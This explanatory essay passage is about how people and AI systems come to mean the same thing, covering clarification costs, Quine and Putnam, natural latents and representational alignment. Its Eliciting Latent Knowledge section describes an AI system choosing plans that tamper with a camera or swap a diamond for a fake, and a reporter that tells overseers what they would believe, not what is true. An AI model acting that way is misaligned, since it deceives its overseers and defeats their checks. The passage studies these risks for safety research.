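For Ana's request, the record might show that she and the assistant have agreed that "old" means no order in five years, that they have not decided whether "remove" means archive or delete, and that supplier records are ruled out. Ana could correct an entry before the assistant acted on it.

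Bingham tested the program on recorded games between people, so it could only listen. Given one description, its first choice among 12 figures was right 41.7% of the time, compared with about 77% to 80% for human matchers and 8.3% by chance. The program's accuracy fell to 29.2% after a filter removed search results that closely resembled the figures. These scores measure how well the program guesses, not whether a visible record helps anyone catch a mistake. The program also cannot withdraw a link it has marked as agreed, so a wrong guess would stay in the record as if both partners had accepted it.

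Wray and colleagues propose a broader record with three parts: what the agent believes, what it thinks its human teammate believes, and what it thinks they share. This could show that the assistant has no record of last month's orders while Ana does. They had not tested the proposal when they wrote the paper.

Ordinary graphical interfaces already help users find and repair mismatches in meaning. Benotti and Blackburn point out that a user can select an object directly, see the result at once and expect it to stay where she put it. A list of customers with a tick beside each selected name would have shown Ana which ones the system counted as "old", and a button marked "Delete permanently" would have shown her that "remove" meant permanent deletion.

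### When a question is worth asking

Every check takes time, and a badly timed one can cause an accident. Klein and colleagues cite research on flights in which pilots missed critical steps after air traffic controllers asked them for information during a checklist.

Telling a model to ask more questions does not ensure that it asks them at the right moments. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more, follow-up questions in the emotional support chats rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of its messages, compared with 27.9% for people. But its clarification questions still did not come where people's did. Someone asked many needless questions may stop reading them carefully and miss the useful ones.

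According to Clark and Brennan, people try to minimize the total work both partners do to understand each other well enough. Saying something rough and fixing it is often easier than finding perfect wording first. If Ana asks for a draft email and dislikes the tone, one correction may take less work than five questions in advance.

A rough rule is to check when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance of a mismatch, d the chance that the check would catch it, L the loss it would prevent and c the cost of the check. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant has misunderstood Ana, and that a one-minute look at its selection would catch 80% of mistakes. If it is about to delete records that would take ten hours to rebuild, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes on average. If it is only moving them to an archive, and she could restore them in five minutes, the check saves 0.2 minutes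 and is not worth making.

An assistant can therefore skip many questions by making its actions reversible, but only if somebody notices the mistake in time. People may be slower to speak up with a machine. Abbaschian cites a 2016 study by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, in which people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent. An assistant should not take Ana's silence as approval when it is about to do something she cannot undo.

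Under the same rule, the assistant should also check more when an instruction has come through other people or systems, and after a correction, because p is probably higher then. To limit interruptions, it can sort the records first, put the doubtful ones at the top of the list, and ask Ana once, just before it deletes anything.

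## Can a person and an AI system refer to the same thing if their concepts differ?

Ana could check what her assistant meant by "old" because she could think of the ways it might have misread her. Suppose another AI system predicts which pallets will arrive damaged, using patterns in vibration and humidity that don't match any human category. It tells her in fluent English that a pallet is "safe", and she has never caught it in a mistake. She can't list the ways its "safe" might differ from hers, so she doesn't know which case to test.

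### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that no amount of behaviour could settle what a word refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his best-known example, in which a translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits, but so does "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an attached part of one, so the speaker will agree to "gavagai?" on the same occasions under either translation.

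The translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to favour "rabbit" over "rabbit part". But she must first translate the speaker's words for "is the same as", and they might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

Quine and Donald Davidson generalised the point with proxy functions, which systematically replace every object with another. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, says they aimed to show that the use of a language is compatible with indefinitely many reference relations. For example, each bay number could refer to the patch of roof above the bay, and "is full" could apply to patches with a full bay below. "Bay 3 is full" would then be true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

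Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never fully settles any scientific theory either, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that different translations would still fit all the physical facts. Other critics point out that his conclusion would leave people unable to know what they mean by their own words.

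Quine accepted that translation works in practice. The translator chooses "rabbit" because she assumes that the speaker, like her, believes in rabbits. This assumption is riskier with an AI system, which may not divide up the world as people do. But many of Quine's alternatives are harmless. For example, a reading on which "bay 3" refers to a patch of roof would not cause anyone to misplace a pallet. Ana only needs to worry about readings that would give different answers in some situation she cares about.

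### Sharing a referent through the world

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that what speakers have in mind does not determine what their words refer to. He imagined a planet like Earth whose lakes hold a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before chemists could tell the two apart, a person on each planet could have had the same thoughts about "water" and still referred to different liquids, because each used the word for the liquid in their local lakes. Putnam also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His "elm" still referred to elms, because other members of his community could recognise them.

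People can refer to the same thing even when their concepts of it differ. A child and a chemist, for example, think of water very differently but refer to the same liquid.

Philosophers disagree about whether this helps a language model. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they defined meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, replied that the words in the training text are connected to the world by their history. If a model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for the mathematician Peano, its "Peano" may refer to him too.

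*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a word's referent requires intending to use the word as others do, a condition that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke. Whether models have intentions is disputed. One way around this is to treat a model as a kind of library, which passes on the meaning of its texts without meaning anything itself. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) raises the problem that models also seem to produce new names for new things, whose referents no earlier text could have supplied.

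Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Ana needs more than shared reference. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms, but he could not tell elms from beeches, so he could not have been relied on to fell the right tree. Similarly, if the system's "safe" has its ordinary English meaning, that determines what would make its answer true, but it does not show that the system's answers depend on whether the pallet is safe.

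### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this worry into a technical problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery:

1. A predictor takes in the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. People judge which predicted videos look good.
3. The system searches for actions that lead to such videos and carries them out.

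Some plans will look good because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the swap or the tampering. The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

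Two very different reporters could pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, the predictor might store what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the diamond's position and checks which description fits. A "human simulator" instead works out what a person would conclude from the video.

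| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it out in full view | No | No |
| A robber takes it after clumsily taping a photograph over the lens | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a fake that nobody could detect on camera | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first three cases, and both reporters get a perfect score on those. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the human simulator because the simulator copies their mistakes.

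Christiano and colleagues tried to find training data that would separate the two, and found a possible failure each time:

- A person could secretly plan the tampering and then label the result. But a reporter could still reason entirely in human concepts, only more thoroughly than the person watching.
- AI assistants could teach people more about the world. But the predictor might learn things that would take far more computing to explain to people than to learn.
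- People could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the term "ontology mismatch" for a difference between the concepts in an AI system's model of the world and those in a person's. It discusses training a "reporter" to answer questions about what another model, the predictor, knows. The reporter might translate the predictor's knowledge into human concepts, or it might only simulate the answers a human would give. Penalising complicated reporters could favour translation, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and a translator needs only a mapping between the two sets of concepts. But if the predictor is large enough and its concepts differ enough from a person's, the translator could be more complicated than the simulator.

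The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then held a prize contest. *ELK prize results* describes one idea that uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator will give the same answer in both, so designers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn the reward by responding to any hidden difference, such as the colour of a robber's socks.

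In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that one broad approach cannot guarantee success. This approach rewards answers that an evaluator believes are correct, and does not favor any of the systems that perform equally well. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the AI system considers most probable, whether or not it is true. If the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some other situation, the training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in all situations will simulate the evaluator.

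The first result is qualified with "may", so such training could still produce an honest system by luck or because of how the learning process works. The result also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal computation. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight is, across a range of qualities, and then asking at deployment for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern beyond the best evaluator used in training.

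Friedl and colleagues assume that the person and the AI system have the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. The simulator problem therefore arises even when concepts match perfectly. If the concepts don't match, the difficulty is more basic. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerns something missing from the system's model.

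### What did Alice want?

A mismatch in concepts can also mislead an AI system that learns what people want by watching them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only by going through a building. She doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she likes fast food.

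Standard methods estimate a person's rewards, R, from their actions, ζ, on the assumption that the person plans with a correct picture of the situation. Rane and colleagues estimate R together with the person's own simplified picture, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

Suppose we watch three trips. On the first, the bakery opens onto the street and Alice goes there. On the other two, the bakery is in the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. Assume she acts in line with her preferences and beliefs 90% of the time, and that both preferences are equally likely at the start.

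| | Probability of these trips if she prefers the bakery | If she prefers the restaurant | Chance that she prefers the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer assumes she knows about the building | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 10% |
| Observer gives even odds that she knows | ½ × 0.009 + ½ × 0.9³ = 0.369 | 0.081 | 82% |

Rane and colleagues tested this with mazes in which some walkers treated a solid-looking block as an obstacle, although parts of it were passable. In one scenario, a walker preferred a goal that she mostly thought she could not reach. The standard method gave the wrong answer about her with high confidence, while the joint method and 70% of the 100 human participants got it right. In each of the other three scenarios, 98% or 99% of participants were right.

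The experiment used one possible misunderstanding, which the researchers had programmed into the joint method in advance. A real observer would have to think of it unaided. The title also overstates the result. The successful observer had a better picture of the maze than Alice did, and allowed for hers. It needed a model of her concepts, which is a weaker requirement than sharing them.

### When translation is guaranteed

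An AI system's ontology may also change as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed translating the system's goals into the new ontology with a map, φ, from each state in the new model to probabilities over states in the old one. If a new state corresponds to "diamond safe" with probability 0.8, and only that outcome has value, the new state gets 0.8 of the value. φ is based on the structure of the two models and ignores their labels, but structure can allow more than one map. For example, a row of seven bays has the same structure from either end, so the first bay in one model could match either the first or the last in the other.

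Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concept has a translation into another agent's concepts. They study latent variables, which an agent uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly.

Suppose every delivery to the warehouse consists of two sealed crates, X₁ and X₂. Both hold glass or both hold acid, and each has its own random serial number. Ana explains the pattern with a latent variable Λ, the product. It meets two conditions:

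- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once Ana knows that the delivery is glass, opening one crate tells her nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Opening either crate reveals the product.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Suppose Ben thinks only about suppliers. Northgate and Hill send glass, and Marsh sends acid. He and Ana make the same predictions about the crates, and his variable also fully explains why the crates match. By the theorem, Ana's variable must then be a function of Ben's. Northgate and Hill translate as "glass", and Marsh as "acid". Ben's variable must account for whatever the two crates have in common, and the product is visible in both, so his variable determines the product.

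The guarantee works in only one direction, because the supplier cannot be inferred from "glass". It would also fail if Ana's variable included the first crate's serial number. That variable would still satisfy mediation, but the serial number could not be inferred from the second crate, and Ben could not recover it. Wentworth and Lorell proved that natural latents are the only variables with this guarantee if the other agent may use any variable that satisfies mediation.

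In real cases, the theorem's conditions usually hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree, and knowing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. By the theorem, someone who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can recover Carol's result with at most 2 × 0.058 (about 0.12) bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit without any information. Temperature is a more useful example. It can be determined from any sizeable portion of a gas, and distant portions have almost nothing else in common.

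This is a good reason to expect an AI system's model to contain equivalents of many everyday concepts. It helps less with the vault, because the theorem assumes that both agents predict the same observations, and the danger there comes from a system that can predict what people can't. Wentworth and Lorell also note that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. And some concepts that matter to people may not qualify. For example, Ana counts a customer as old after five years without an order, but customers' behaviour doesn't have to change at five years.

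The theorem also doesn't determine which of Quine's translations is correct. "A rabbit is present" and "an undetached rabbit part is present" are true at the same times, so they count as the same latent. Treating them as the same is adequate for tasks such as moving pallets or catching rabbits.

### How similar are the insides?

Researchers have also measured representational alignment, the degree to which two agents' internal representations treat the same items as similar and different. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgments by people and two older AI models about which of several objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, was the odd one out. The 66 dimensions that best explained each model's choices were mostly easy to interpret (one was "animal-related") and aligned strongly with the dimensions that explained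 people's choices.

The match is weaker for figurative language. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of sentences agreed fairly well with people's. But models resembled people much less than people resembled each other in which sentences they treated as alike.

Models trained on different kinds of data also converge to some extent. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text, and found that their representations of pictures and matching captions partly aligned. The alignment held when the researchers changed a picture's appearance, but collapsed when they removed objects from it or scrambled the caption's word order. It also matched people's judgments of which captions best fitted a picture.

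In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on a single statistical picture of reality as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the apparent convergence was an artifact of how similarity was measured. Many similarity scores rise with the number of values in a representation, even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

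To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that each caption went with a random picture, and recalculated the score many times. They then counted only similarity above what shuffled pairs typically reach. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Agreement remained on which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how near they are.

Later work has not settled the matter. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that alignment weakens as the standard for agreement gets stricter, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that four studies with different criteria reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) points out that people's own judgments depend on context and can be asymmetric, so no fixed set of distances captures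 them.

Even a perfect score would not show that two agents refer to the same thing. When Ana counts bays from the door and Ben counts from the office, both place "bay 3" next to "bay 4" and two away from "bay 5". The distances between the bay names would match perfectly, although six of the seven names refer to different bays. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that structural similarity alone does not fix what a representation is about.

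A high average score can also hide the one difference that matters. With 1,854 objects there are about 1.7 million pairs, so the score would barely change if a model treated diamonds and good fakes as the same thing. And a faithful representation doesn't ensure a faithful answer, because the human simulator could be attached to a predictor that represents the diamond exactly as a person would.

### When is overlap enough?

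One view, stated in the title of Rane and colleagues' paper, is that AI systems need people's concepts before they can learn people's values. The other is that their concepts need only overlap enough for the task, as long as people can correct the remaining differences. Quine's translator works this way, and so do people whose concepts of a finch differ. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, likewise describes value alignment as iterative and two-way.

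For most everyday requests, both views recommend much the same thing. They differ in cases like these.

| Case | If shared concepts come first | If overlap plus correction is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ana can see and undo the result | Compare concepts before starting | Start, and fix mistakes as they appear |
| The system learns from behaviour without asking | Model what each person knows and notices | Wait for people to object |
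| The situation is unlike any in training | Test how the system extends its concepts | Rely on past success until something goes wrong |
| Nobody can see the outcome, as in the vault | Hold back until the system's reports are trustworthy | Carry on, since nobody has found a mistake |

Correction is the better policy in the first case, where mistakes do little harm. In the second, whether it is better depends on whether people would recognise a mistake. Alice, for example, might accept a string of fast-food vouchers without ever learning that the bakery was an option. Correction fails in the last case because no one would notice anything wrong.

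Searching for plans makes a small mismatch more dangerous. Suppose a system and people agree about whether a plan is safe for 999 plans out of 1,000. If the system picks a plan at random, the chance of a disagreement is 0.1%. If it searches 10,000 plans for the one that looks best, they will disagree about roughly ten, and the system may choose one of those because tampering with a camera is a very good way to make a plan look best.

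Even then, the system doesn't have to think as people do. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A predictor that models physics very differently from people would be acceptable if its reporter answered those questions honestly. Ana can likewise let her damage predictor decide which pallets to inspect first, since she will open them all anyway. Before she lets it exempt drums of acid from inspection, she should open a random sample of those it classifies as safe, including some from suppliers and weather conditions that are new to it.
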